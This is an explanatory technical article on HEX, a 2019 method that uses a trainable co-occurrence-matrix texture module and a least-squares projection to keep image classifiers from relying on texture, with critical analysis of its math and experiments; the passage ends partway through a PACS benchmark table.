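# HEX: projecting texture statistics out of image representations (Wang, He, Lipton and Xing, ICLR 2019)

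## What problem was HEX meant to solve?

HEX is a method for training image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "smile". It is meant to stop a classifier from relying on the texture of its training images, so that it keeps working on pictures with different textures. Haohan Wang, Zexue He, Zachary Lipton and Eric Xing introduced it in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, an oral presentation at ICLR 2019, one of the main machine learning conferences. During training, a small added module measures texture, and a projection step then removes from the classifier's scores whatever can be predicted from the module's scores. The name is short for "heteroscedastic regression", a statistical technique described in the paper's appendix.

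HEX was meant to address distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Developers usually test a classifier on images from the same collection as the training images, and a good score on such a test is weak evidence that the classifier will work on images from elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for facial expressions. The training labels may all be correct, but people in the photographs might smile more often outdoors and frown more often in airports. The label then correlates with the scenery as well as with the mouth. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that lowers the error, so the classifier may well learn both. A test set from the same source would not expose the mistake, because its smiles are mostly outdoors too, but the classifier could fail when somebody smiles in an airport. People cope far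 better with such changes. Most of us would agree on the labels for photographs of astronauts smiling and frowning on Mars.

The scenery in this example is a superficial statistic, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. Other names for the same idea include spurious correlation, confounding factor and dataset bias, as Wang (2021) points out in *Toward Robust Machine Learning by Countering Superficial Features*, a doctoral thesis that grew partly out of HEX.

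### What the developer has to work with

The difficulty of handling distribution shift depends on what the developer knows about the images the model will face. Researchers call each source or style of data a domain, so photographs might be one domain and sketches another. Suppose the smile classifier is going to be used in an airport. If the developer has airport photographs, even without labels for the expressions, the task is domain adaptation, which means training for a known target domain using some of its data. If no airport photographs exist yet, the task is domain generalization, which means training a model to work on domains it has never had access to. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and describes adaptation as usually using unlabelled data from the target.

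Most domain generalization methods train on images with domain labels, which identify the source of each image, such as a beach or an office. With these labels, a method can detect that foliage is correlated with smiling in one domain but not in another, and give foliage less weight.

HEX also doesn't need tags that identify each image's source. The developer has only a set of images with class labels, possibly from many sources. The conference abstract of *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* calls this "unguided domain generalization", and Wang's thesis later renamed it domain generalization without domain IDs. The setting is realistic because people often assemble datasets from many places without recording where each item came from. Wang and colleagues mention video sentiment analysis, where the sources varied considerably within a single dataset.

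The paper's two abstracts differ on what distinguishes HEX from rival generalization methods. The full paper's abstract describes the rivals as requiring samples from the target distribution, which would make them adaptation methods. The conference version correctly describes them as requiring labels that identify which distribution each training image belongs to.

Without target data, no method can succeed on the training images alone. It must also assume what stays constant between the training domains and the unseen one, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) notes that the field's algorithms differ in this assumption. A method with domain labels can estimate what stays constant by comparing domains. The unguided setting has no such labels, so HEX relies instead on a person's prior belief that texture is superficial.

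### Why suspicion fell on texture

By 2019 that belief had experimental support, mostly from work on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) tried to explain why CNNs scored very well on test images but could give confident wrong answers when the images were altered in ways a human would hardly notice. A network that had learned what a car is should not fail this way. Jo and Bengio proposed that training and test photographs share many superficial cues, enough for a network to do well on the test without learning the concepts at all.

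To check, they needed images with the same objects but different surface statistics. They made these with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. One filter blurred the picture by deleting every frequency beyond a set radius. The other deleted each frequency with a probability of 0.1, using the same random pattern for the whole dataset. The objects stayed recognizable, though the evidence is a set of sample images, not a trial with human viewers.

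They then trained networks on one version of the images and tested them on every version. The table gives the error rates of their deepest network, which has 200 layers, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes.

| Training images | Errors on unfiltered images | Errors on low-frequency images | Errors on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
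| Low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.3% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many errors on the blurred ones. Lost information cannot be the main reason, since the network trained on blurred images got only 7.07% of them wrong. The network trained on randomly filtered images had the widest gap, 28 percentage points. Depth hardly mattered, since a 92-layer network had gaps of nearly the same size. Jo and Bengio found the same pattern in a milder form on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the networks trained on unfiltered or randomly filtered images had gaps of 6 to 8 points.

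Training on all three versions together shrank the gap to under 2 points. Jo and Bengio doubted that this solved the problem. They thought the network had more likely become superficially robust to these particular filters, and that some other alteration would open a new gap. Their doubt also applies to HEX, because a method that removes one specified feature doesn't protect against others.

Strictly, the experiment shows that CNNs depended on the frequency content of their training images, which includes more than texture. But fine textures consist of high spatial frequencies, as the textbook chapter *Texture* explains, and Wang and colleagues define their target as "high-frequency textural information". Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) provided more direct evidence in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another,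 such as a cat with elephant skin. When a standard network named one of the two, it chose the texture 77.9% of the time, while people chose the shape 95.9% of the time.

By the end of 2019, the idea had become background knowledge. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to HEX, described CNNs as "known to rely more on high-frequency patterns that humans deem superficial". Later researchers have disputed this belief, including Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

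### The assumption behind the method

Wang and colleagues say their essential assumption is that a model will rely more on the features that define the class if it depends less on superficial features that people already know about. Under this assumption, a smile classifier that can't use the foliage has to use the mouth.

This is a premise that the paper does not prove. A classifier that cannot use texture might turn to some other shortcut. An outdoor background may have a texture of leaves or gravel, but it also has a horizon and a typical brightness, which would mislead the smile classifier just as badly in an airport. Removing texture also discards useful evidence when the texture belongs to the class, as fur does to a bear.

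A person has to name the superficial feature in advance and supply a way of measuring it, because HEX does not discover such features itself. Wang and colleagues say that backgrounds, textures and subtle changes of color should not affect the meaning of an image in many tasks, and they focus on texture. Wang later described the general method as two steps, identifying a superficial feature and then forcing the model to ignore it, and added that such features can still be useful when the goal is accuracy on data from the same source.

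### Measuring texture by counting neighbors

To measure texture, Wang and colleagues turned to the gray-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM). Haralick, Dinstein and Shanmugam (1973), in *Textural features for image classification*, used it to classify microscope photographs of five kinds of sandstone, aerial photographs of eight kinds of land use, and satellite images, with test accuracies of 89%, 82% and 83% respectively. In those tasks, texture was what had to be recognized. Whether texture counts as superficial therefore depends on the task, and the method cannot determine whether it does.

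A GLCM is a table of counts. First fix a direction and a distance, say one pixel to the right. The entry in row *k* and column *l* is then the number of places where a pixel of gray level *k* has a pixel of gray level *l* as its right-hand neighbor. If A(r, c) is the gray level in row r and column c of the image, the definition is

$$G_{k,l} = \sum_{r}\sum_{c} I\big(A(r,c)=k\big)\; I\big(A(r,c+1)=l\big)$$

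where I equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every pixel that has a right-hand neighbor. Users commonly compute such tables for four directions: horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals, as Sebastian V, Unnikrishnan and Balakrishnan (2012), in *Grey Level Co-occurrence Matrices*, describe.

Here is a 3 by 3 image with three gray levels, where 0 is black, 1 is gray and 2 is white:

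```
0 0 1
1 2 2
0 1 2
```

Each row contains two left-to-right pairs. The top row has 0–0 and 0–1, the middle row 1–2 and 2–2, and the bottom row 0–1 and 1–2. Entering these six pairs in the table gives:

| Left pixel | Right pixel 0 | Right pixel 1 | Right pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Haralick and Shanmugam, in *Computer Classification of Reservoir Sandstones*, count every pair in both orders, so a 0–1 pair also adds one to the 1–0 cell and the table is symmetric. Wang and colleagues count in one direction only, as here. The table's size depends on the number of gray levels, not the size of the image. An ordinary image with 256 levels would need 65,536 cells, so users often merge levels first, and Haralick and Shanmugam worked with 16.

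The example image has three pixels of each gray level. Rearranging the same nine pixels into flat bands, with 0 0 0 at the top, 1 1 1 in the middle and 2 2 2 at the bottom, changes the six pairs to 0–0, 1–1 and 2–2, twice each. All six now lie on the table's diagonal, up from two. A tally of gray levels would be identical for both images, but their GLCMs differ. The table reflects texture because the counts for smooth surfaces fall on or near the diagonal, while those for speckled or rough surfaces spread away from it.

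The counts lose overall shape because they don't record where in the image each pair occurred. Swapping the top and bottom rows of the example leaves the table unchanged. Similarly, if a photograph of a face were cut into strips one pixel high and the strips were shuffled, the left-to-right GLCM would stay the same, although a smile would no longer be visible. A vertical GLCM would change, but it too records only adjacent pixels, while a mouth or the outline of a cat is an arrangement of many pixels over a much longer distance. *Texture* lists as a drawback that the method ignores the shapes of the elements in a texture and so suits textures with large elements poorly.

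The limited capacity of the classical gray-level co-occurrence matrix, otherwise a drawback, suited Wang and colleagues because they wanted a measure that could capture texture but not meaning. The separation is imperfect, since a digit with many strokes has more borders between dark and light than a plain one, and those borders affect the matrix's counts. The classical matrix also has no parameters to adjust during training, so HEX replaces it with a trainable version, the neural gray-level co-occurrence matrix.

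## How does HEX measure texture and remove it?

Training adjusts each of a network's parameters in small steps, using a gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes. A classical GLCM gives no useful gradient because its entries are counts, which either jump by a whole number or stay the same. The neural gray-level co-occurrence matrix (NGLCM) replaces the counting with operations whose outputs change gradually.

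### Building the texture table

Wang and colleagues first reduce the image from 256 gray levels to 16, which their preliminary experiments suggested was enough. The module has two adjustable thresholds per gray level, so this step cuts the thresholds from 512 to 32 and shrinks the table to 256 cells.

The module then lays the rows of the image end to end to form one long row of pixels, *a*. Multiplying *a* by a fixed matrix of ones, minus ones and zeros gives a second row, *d*, which holds each pixel's value minus the value of the pixel before it. A pixel and its difference carry the same information as a pixel and its neighbor, since anyone who knows one pair can work out the other. For the 3 by 3 image used earlier to explain the GLCM, the two rows are:

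```
pixels (a)        0  0  1  1  2  2  0  1  2
differences (d)   0  0  1  0  1  0 -2  1  1
```

Laying the rows end to end creates a few false neighbors, because the first pixel of each row follows the last pixel of the row above. The −2 in the example comes from such a pair. In a 28 by 28 image, 28 of the 784 differences are false, including the one for the first pixel, which has no pixel before it.

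The next step replaces the yes-or-no test of a count with a clipped ramp:

$$s(a;\phi)=\min\big(\max(a-\phi,\,0),\,1\big)$$

The result is 0 for a value at or below the threshold φ, 1 for a value at least one level above it, and a fraction in between. The module applies 16 thresholds to every pixel and 16 others to every difference. It then multiplies the two sets of results to get a 16 by 16 table:

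$$G=s(a;\phi_a)\;s(d;\phi_b)^{T}$$

The module fills the cell in row *k* and column *l* by multiplying each pixel's result under pixel threshold *k* by its result under difference threshold *l*, then adding up these products over the whole image. (The formula in the conference paper has *b* where it should have *d*, an error Wang corrected in the thesis.) A small multilayer perceptron (MLP) turns the 256 cells into the final texture representation.

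### Is the result still a co-occurrence matrix?

Wang and colleagues claim that *G* equals the classical GLCM, apart from the order of the cells and a scaling factor, if the thresholds take the distinct values *n* − ε. Here *n* runs over the gray levels and ε is a small number.

The 3 by 3 example contradicts this. If ε is small enough to ignore and both thresholds are 0, the cell counts the places where a pixel is above 0 and brighter than the pixel before it. These are the two 0–1 pairs and the two 1–2 pairs, so the count is 4. The classical table counts the two kinds of pair in separate cells. Raising the pixel threshold to 1 leaves only the two 1–2 pairs. The full table contains a 4, a 2 and seven zeros, while the classical one has two 1s, two 2s and five zeros, so no reordering or rescaling can turn one into the other.

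The table holds running totals instead of separate counts because a ramp registers everything above its threshold. This does little harm, since the weights of the MLP can recover a separate count by subtracting one cell from its neighbor (here 4 − 2 = 2).

The differences are a bigger problem because, with 16 gray levels, they range from −15 to 15 and so have 31 possible values. The 16 thresholds give only 16 totals for each pixel threshold, which is too few to determine 31 counts. The proposed thresholds also run from about 0 to 15, so a pixel that is darker than the one before it always gives 0, no matter how much darker it is.

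The claim matters less in practice because Wang and colleagues drop the restriction and let training move the thresholds freely, including below zero. The module in HEX therefore only resembles the GLCM, but apart from the few false neighbors, it still adds up values from adjacent pixels without recording their positions. The thresholds get little training signal, because only values on the sloping part of a ramp affect its gradient. Since gray levels are whole numbers, at most one level per threshold falls there at any time.

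### Three sets of class scores

The main network has two parts. An encoder, *h*, turns the image into a representation, and a final layer, *f*, turns that representation into class scores. HEX attaches the texture representation, *g*, to the end of *h* and feeds the combined list of numbers to *f*. Replacing one part or the other with zeros gives three versions of the scores:

$$F_A=f([h,g]),\qquad F_G=f([0,g]),\qquad F_P=f([h,0])$$

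$F_A$ uses both branches, $F_G$ uses only texture and $F_P$ uses only the main network. Training uses minibatches, which are small groups of images, so each output is a table with one row per image and one column per class. Wang and colleagues also normalize each column of *h* and *g* in every minibatch because they noticed that HEX works better when the two are on the same scale.

### The projection

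The obvious way to remove texture would be to subtract $F_G$ from $F_A$. But the result can still be correlated with $F_G$, as the paper's appendix points out, so HEX uses linear regression instead. For each class *k*, it finds the combination of texture scores that comes closest to the combined scores, by choosing the coefficients β that minimize

$$\left\lVert F_A^{(k)}-F_G\,\beta\right\rVert^2$$

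where $F_A^{(k)}$ is column *k* of $F_A$. At the minimum, the leftover part is orthogonal to every column of $F_G$, meaning that multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up gives zero. If it were not, using slightly more or less of that column would improve the fit. This condition gives $\beta=(F_G^TF_G)^{-1}F_G^TF_A^{(k)}$. Subtracting the fitted part from every column produces the scores that HEX trains on:

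$$F_L=\left(I-F_G(F_G^TF_G)^{-1}F_G^T\right)F_A$$

The projection removes from each class's scores whatever a linear formula can predict from the texture scores of all the classes.

Consider a single column and a minibatch of three images, with texture scores $F_G=(1,1,0)$ and combined scores $F_A=(2,0,1)$. Then $F_G^TF_G=2$ and $F_G^TF_A=2$, so β is 1 and

$$F_L=(2,0,1)-1\cdot(1,1,0)=(1,-1,1)$$

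The result is orthogonal to the texture scores, since 1·1 + 1·(−1) + 0·1 = 0. Plain subtraction gives the same answer here only because β is 1. If the texture scores were twice as large, (2,2,0), β would fall to ½ and $F_L$ would not change. Subtraction would then give (0,−2,1), which is not orthogonal to the texture scores.

Training adjusts the encoder, the texture module and the final layer together to reduce the loss, which measures the error between $F_L$ and the correct labels. After training, the model predicts from $F_P$ without running the texture module, so it needs no more computation than an ordinary classifier.

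### The scores used at test time

This switch from $F_L$ to $F_P$ has a consequence that follows from the paper's formulas, though the paper does not discuss it. If the final layer is linear and has no constant term, each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so $F_A=F_P+F_G$. The projection turns $F_G into zero, so $F_L$ is the projection of $F_P$, the main network's own scores. The texture branch affects $F_L$ only by determining what the projection removes.

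In the worked example, $F_P$ is (1,−1,1). Adding five times the texture scores gives (6,4,1). The projection removes the addition and returns (1,−1,1) again, so the loss is unchanged. Training therefore does not penalize a model whose own scores depend heavily on texture, and at test time the model uses those scores unprojected.

The loss neither rewards nor penalizes texture in $F_P$. Training therefore doesn't encourage a network to develop a dependence on texture that the projection would remove, but it also doesn't discourage one that the network already has, perhaps from earlier training.

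A later method, *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), avoids the switch. It uses the same least-squares residual to remove the influence of recorded facts, such as which hospital's scanner produced an image, from the features inside a network. It keeps a running average of the regression coefficients during training and still subtracts the fitted part at test time. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) describes the method as a popular technique.

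### Orthogonal does not mean independent

The abstract of the HEX paper uses the phrase "independence introduced by projecting", but projection produces orthogonality, which is a much weaker property than independence. Suppose three images have texture scores of −1, 0 and 1, and residual scores of 1, −2 and 1. The two sets of scores are orthogonal and uncorrelated, yet the texture score completely determines the residual, which is always 2 less than 3 times the square of the texture score. A classifier that picks a class whenever the residual is positive would therefore be relying entirely on texture.

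The appendix justifies using a linear method by mistakenly calling the only remaining operation, the argmax, linear. The argmax picks the class with the highest score, so doubling all the scores leaves its output unchanged, whereas a linear function's output would double. The regression formula is still valid, but removing linear traces of texture from the scores does not guarantee that the chosen class is unaffected by texture.

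Even linear traces of texture can survive, because the regression has no constant term. In the worked example, $F_L=(1,-1,1)$ is orthogonal to $F_G=(1,1,0)$, but their correlation is −0.5. Correlation depends on how two quantities vary around their averages, and neither average is zero here. According to *LEACE* (2023), a study of erasing concepts from representations, a concept is hidden from linear predictors if and only if its covariance with the representation is zero. Orthogonality without centering does not ensure this. HEX would meet the condition within a minibatch if the normalization set the average of each texture column to zero and the final layer had no constant term, but the paper says only that normalization puts the two representations on the same scale.

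Later researchers have treated the nonlinear part as a separate problem. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes first removing the linear traces of a concept and then applying a nonlinear method to what is left. Lu and colleagues evaluated their method with distance correlation, which also measures nonlinear dependence and is zero only when two quantities are independent.

### Why the minibatch must be large

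The projection needs the inverse of $F_G^TF_G$, which exists only if the columns of $F_G$ are linearly independent, so the minibatch must contain at least as many images as there are classes. If the two numbers are equal and $F_G$ is invertible, its columns can reproduce any set of scores, so the regression fits the scores exactly and $F_L$ is zero. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for more images than classes. They call this realistic because the number of classes is usually far smaller than the largest minibatch a modern computer can handle.

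If a minibatch barely meets the condition, the projection still removes most of the signal. With *b* images and *c* classes, each column of scores starts with *b* dimensions and the projection removes *c* of them. In a minibatch of 128 images, 118 dimensions remain for a 10-class problem but only 28 for a 100-class problem. A problem with 1,000 classes would need more than 1,000 images per minibatch. Even in a large minibatch, the columns of $F_G$ can never be independent if the texture representation has fewer numbers than there are classes and the final layer is linear without a constant term.

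Small minibatches also make the coefficients unreliable. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (Vento, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested this for metadata normalization, which also estimates its coefficients from one minibatch at a time. On 1,262 brain scans, metadata normalization had an accuracy of 41.2% with minibatches of 20 and 46.2% with minibatches of 240. The paper's alternative, which learns the coefficients gradually over the whole training set, stayed between 50.7% and 51.9%. This problem may be worse for HEX when there are many classes, because HEX fits a coefficient for every class's texture scores.

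When the inverse doesn't exist, the standard remedy is ridge regression, which adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry of $F_G^TF_G$. This guarantees an inverse but doesn't fully remove the texture. With λ = 2 in the worked example, β drops from 1 to ½ and the residual becomes (1.5, −0.5, 1), which is no longer orthogonal to the texture scores.

Wang and colleagues did not want another setting to tune, so in their appendix they rewrite the ridge formula as a heteroscedastic regression, in which the size of the noise can vary between observations. They then estimate λ from the data by maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting statistical models. This step gave HEX its name, but they found it slow and sensitive to noise and recommend using a larger minibatch instead.

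The rewritten formula also contains an error. λ cancels out, leaving the original least-squares coefficients, and the formula uses the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse exactly when $F_G^TF_G$ has none. The simple ridge version does solve this problem.

### When the texture module learns nothing useful

Wang and colleagues warn that training everything at once may lead to a trivial solution, in which $F_G$ learns "garbage information" and HEX reduces to the baseline, the same network trained in the ordinary way. If the texture scores are noise, projecting them out removes almost nothing that matters, and the classifier can still use texture.

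The formulas suggest that this has a systematic cause. Suppose the texture scores could reproduce the correct labels exactly within a minibatch. $F_L$ would then be orthogonal to the labels, so the scores in each column would add up to zero over the images of any one class. Under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, such scores can do no better than giving every class equal probability. A texture module that learns to predict the labels therefore raises the training loss, and joint training tends to push the module away from the textures HEX is supposed to remove.

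A related problem is that removing an unwanted variable also removes useful information when that variable is correlated with the label. Lu and colleagues addressed this by adding the labels to the regression as an extra predictor, then subtracting only the part that belongs to the unwanted variable. HEX does not do this. Wang and colleagues instead tried training heuristics, such as optimizing $F_P$ and $F_G$ one after the other and then freezing some of the weights, but left these out of most of their experiments to keep the method simple.

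### The variants

HEX-ADV addresses the trivial solution by adding a second loss term that penalizes $F_G$ for predicting the labels badly. This pushes the texture module toward textures relevant to the task. Despite its name, HEX-ADV involves no adversarial training.

HEX-ALL predicts from $F_L$ in both training and testing, which removes the mismatch between them. Wang and colleagues note that it is slightly slower because the texture module has to run on every test image. It also needs test images in groups larger than the number of classes, and the prediction for each image depends on the others in its group.

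ADV drops the projection and uses adversarial training to make the main scores, $F_P$, uninformative about the texture scores, $F_G$. It uses gradient reversal, which flips the sign of a training signal, so the main network is trained to discard information that would help predict texture. The network is also trained so that $F_P$ predicts the correct labels.

ADVE applies the same idea one stage earlier. An MLP learns to predict the texture representation *g* from the encoder's representation *h*, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

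Both adversarial variants act directly on the parts of the network used at test time, so they avoid the gap that HEX has. An MLP can also detect nonlinear traces of texture. But the encoder is only trained to remove texture information that this particular predictor can detect, so the rest can stay. In the brain-scan experiment by Vento and colleagues, an adversarial method removed much of the influence of the scanning site but little of the influence of age. Its accuracy was 26% to 28%, compared with 44% to 50% for the untreated baseline.

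## What did the authors' own experiments show?

Wang and colleagues first tested the texture module and the projection separately. They then tested the full method, HEX, on images they had altered themselves and on two public benchmarks.

### Does the module capture only texture?

To choose a texture measure, Wang and colleagues compared the GLCM with two other classical image descriptions. Local binary patterns (LBP) compare each pixel with those around it, and SURF describes the neighborhoods of distinctive points. A classifier used each description to predict either the digit in an image or a superficial property of the image. In one collection, the superficial property was which of four digit datasets the image came from. In the others, it was one of ten rotation angles or one of ten frequency filters.

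| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Chance | LBP | SURF | GLCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mixed datasets | Digit | 10% | 17.9% | 56.3% | 16.4% |
| Four mixed datasets | Source | 25% | 52.7% | 80.9% | 95.2% |
| Rotated digits | Digit | 10% | 15.5% | 70.7% | 21.4% |
| Rotated digits | Angle | 10% | 12.1% | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Filtered digits | Digit | 10% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 22.0% |
| Filtered digits | Filter | 10% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 49.0% |

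On the mixed datasets, the GLCM identified the source almost perfectly and the digit hardly at all, which is the result HEX requires. The result was much weaker on the rotated digits, where the GLCM had the best score of the three for the angle but was still wrong nearly three times out of four.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the trainable version, the NGLCM, using the four mixed datasets. They trained it to recognize digits, did the same with a single ordinary network layer (an MLP), and passed the features from each to naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. At a learning rate of 0.01, naive Bayes identified the source 73.8% of the time from the NGLCM features and 68.6% from the ordinary layer's. It identified the digit 16.1% of the time from the NGLCM features and 44.7% from the ordinary layer's. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the ordinary layer's features gave better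 results for both the source (75.0% against 68.7%) and the digit (53.4% against 14.2%).

The low digit scores are good evidence that the module's structure limits what it can learn, because it was trained to recognize digits. But the test has two weaknesses. Naive Bayes treats each feature separately, so it could miss information in combinations of features. And the published standard deviations describe variation over 100 epochs (passes through the training data), not over repeated training runs.

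Wang and colleagues concede that the NGLCM captures some semantic information. They report that HEX slightly lowers accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, because the projection also removes what the NGLCM has learned about the digits.

### The projection on office objects

Wang and colleagues first tested the projection on Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of object with images from Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera (DSLR). They trained on two sources and tested on the third. The baseline was a small network that received SURF features instead of images, and HEX added features from the classical GLCM. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

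| Training sources | Test source | Baseline | HEX | HEX-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, webcam | DSLR | 40.5% | 34.3% | 21.6% |
| DSLR, webcam | Amazon | 11.2% | 14.7% | 5.5% |
| Amazon, DSLR | Webcam | 40.0% | 37.8% | 15.1% |

HEX beat the baseline only when Amazon was the test source, and its average over the three settings was lower, at 28.9% against 30.6%. Wang and colleagues still find the pattern promising. The webcam and DSLR images often show the same objects against the same backgrounds, while the Amazon images look quite different. A classifier that uses backgrounds should therefore do well when one of these two sources is in the training data and the other is the test source. A classifier that ignores backgrounds should do worse than that in those two settings and better on Amazon, as HEX did.

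This explanation fits the three results, but Wang and colleagues proposed it after seeing them and did not test it by changing the backgrounds. The losses in the first and third settings could also occur if HEX discarded useful information in general. Only the 3.5-point gain on Amazon is evidence against this alternative.

HEX-ALL, the variant that also uses the projected scores at test time, did far worse than HEX in every Office setting. The number of classes may be part of the reason, since the projection removes up to 31 dimensions from each group of test images. Wang and colleagues did not observe significant differences between HEX and its variants on their synthetic datasets, so they chose the fastest as the main version.

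Every published average and standard deviation for HEX-ADV is identical to the one for HEX. HEX-ADV has an extra term in its loss, so five separate runs of each method should not agree this closely. Either the extra term had no effect or one column is a copy of the other. The paper does not discuss the match.

### Backgrounds tied to facial expressions

The next experiment tested the smile example from the paper's introduction. It used pictures of six animated characters showing seven expressions, with over 1,000 pictures for each combination. Wang and colleagues added seven backgrounds and converted the pictures to grayscale at 28 by 28 pixels. The background was correlated with the expression in the training set (half the data) and the validation set (30%). The remaining 20% formed an unbiased test set, in which the background was independent of the expression. They built ten versions of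 the dataset, each with a different strength of correlation.

Wang and colleagues chose a learning rate to suit the baseline, a small CNN, and used it for all the methods, so the setup did not favor HEX. The other methods included DANN, which trains a network so that an image's domain cannot be predicted from its features, and information dropout, which adds noise to limit the information in the features.

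Most methods did well when the misleading feature was weakly correlated with the label in training and got worse as the correlation grew stronger, while HEX and ADV stayed relatively stable. The paper reports these results in a graph of five-run averages with standard deviations, without a table of accuracies. This experiment is the paper's most direct evidence for its central idea, because the correlation is present in training but not in the test.

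Wang and colleagues also tested ablations, versions of a method with one part removed or replaced. When they replaced the NGLCM with an ordinary layer, accuracy fell faster than for any other method as the correlation grew. They think the ordinary layer learned the expressions as well as the backgrounds, so the projection removed both. If so, the texture module's limited capacity matters, as they intended.

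### Frequency filters on digits

A second synthetic test used the two Fourier filters from Jo and Bengio's experiments, one that blurs an image and one that deletes random frequencies. Applying each filter to MNIST gave three versions of the dataset, including the unfiltered original. The training and validation sets contained two of the versions, and the test set contained the third.

Wang and colleagues assigned the training versions in two ways. In the independent case, the filter was unrelated to the digit. In the dependent case, digits 0 to 4 had one version and digits 5 to 9 had the other, so the filter alone narrowed the ten possible digits to five.

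The ablations gave a mixed picture:

- In the independent case, the version with an ordinary layer instead of the NGLCM did best overall.
- In the dependent case, full HEX and the version without the projection did best overall.
- In the hardest setting, with dependent filters in training and randomly filtered images in the test, HEX had a clear advantage.

The independent result does not damage the theory much, because the filter provided no shortcut to the label there. It suggests that some of the benefit in such cases comes from something other than measuring texture. The dependent result is a bigger problem for the theory, because HEX was designed for that situation and a network with the texture module but no projection matched it overall.

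One possible explanation is that the texture branch does some of the prediction during training. Training would then put less pressure on the main network to learn the filter, and the main network may perform better when the texture branch is switched off at test time. The paper does not examine this. Its ablations support the projection in one hard setting, but they don't establish that it is generally what makes HEX work.

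### Rotated digits

Rotated MNIST is a public benchmark in which each angle of rotation is a domain. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and rotated them by 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. With the unrotated originals, this made six domains. They trained each method on five domains and tested it on the sixth.

*Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* (Shankar, Piratla and colleagues, 2018) reported the strongest earlier results. Its method, CrossGrad, alters training images in the direction that most affects a domain classifier, which imitates domains between the known ones. The paper compared CrossGrad with LabelGrad, which does not use domains and alters images in the direction that most increases the error in predicting the label.

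| Test angle | DANN | LabelGrad | CrossGrad | HEX | ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 86.7% | 89.7% | 88.3% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| 15° | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| 30° | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 45° | 97.4% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| 60° | 96.9% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| 75° | 89.1% | 92.1% | 91.4% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Average | 94.3% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

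The paper reports an average accuracy of 95.2% for ADV, but the six accuracies in ADV's row average 95.8%, the same as for HEX. The projection therefore had no advantage over the adversarial alternative on this benchmark.

Both methods beat CrossGrad by about half a percentage point, which is weak evidence that they are better. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the choice of images alone produces a standard error of nearly 1 percentage point. The setups may also have differed. The rivals' figures match those in earlier papers, and one of these, *Best sources forward* (Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues, 2018), describes drawing 1,000 images per digit instead of 1,000 in total. More importantly, the comparison has no plain CNN trained in the same way as HEX, so it cannot show how much HEX itself contributed.

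It is also doubtful that removing texture explains a gain on rotation. The left-to-right GLCM does change when a digit turns, because vertical strokes produce more left-to-right changes in brightness than horizontal ones. But in the authors' comparison, predicting the angle from the GLCM succeeded only 26.7% of the time. Projecting out such a weak signal would leave most of the rotation information in place, unless the trainable module captures much more of it.

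The pattern of errors also suggests that HEX still depended on rotation. HEX was right at least 98.3% of the time at the four middle angles but only about 90% of the time at 0° and 75°, where the training angles all lie on one side. A classifier that no longer depended on rotation should not show such a drop. Shankar and colleagues noted a similar weakness at the two extremes in CrossGrad and explained it as a failure to extrapolate beyond the training domains.

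### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

PACS is a harder benchmark, named after its four domains of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Li, Yang and colleagues created it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) because earlier benchmarks contained only photographs, and modern networks already handled the differences between them fairly well. It has 9,991 images in seven classes, such as dog, guitar and house. Researchers train a method on three domains and test it on the fourth. Moving to an unseen domain lowered accuracy by an average of 20.2% on PACS, twice the drop on VLCS, an older benchmark.

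Wang and colleagues built HEX on AlexNet, an early CNN already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They had trouble training the whole network with HEX, so they worked in two stages. First they trained AlexNet on the three PACS domains in the ordinary way for 10 epochs. Then they froze its lower layers and used HEX to train only the top classifier for 100 epochs.

| Test domain | AlexNet | Fusion | HEX | ADV | HEX's gain over AlexNet |
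|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 63.3% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 64.9% | 3.5 points |
| Cartoons | 63.1% | 66.8% | 69.7% | 69.6% | 6.6 points |
| Photographs | 87.7% | 90.2% | 87.9% | 88.2% | 0.2 points |
| Sketches | 54.0% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.5% | 2.3 points |
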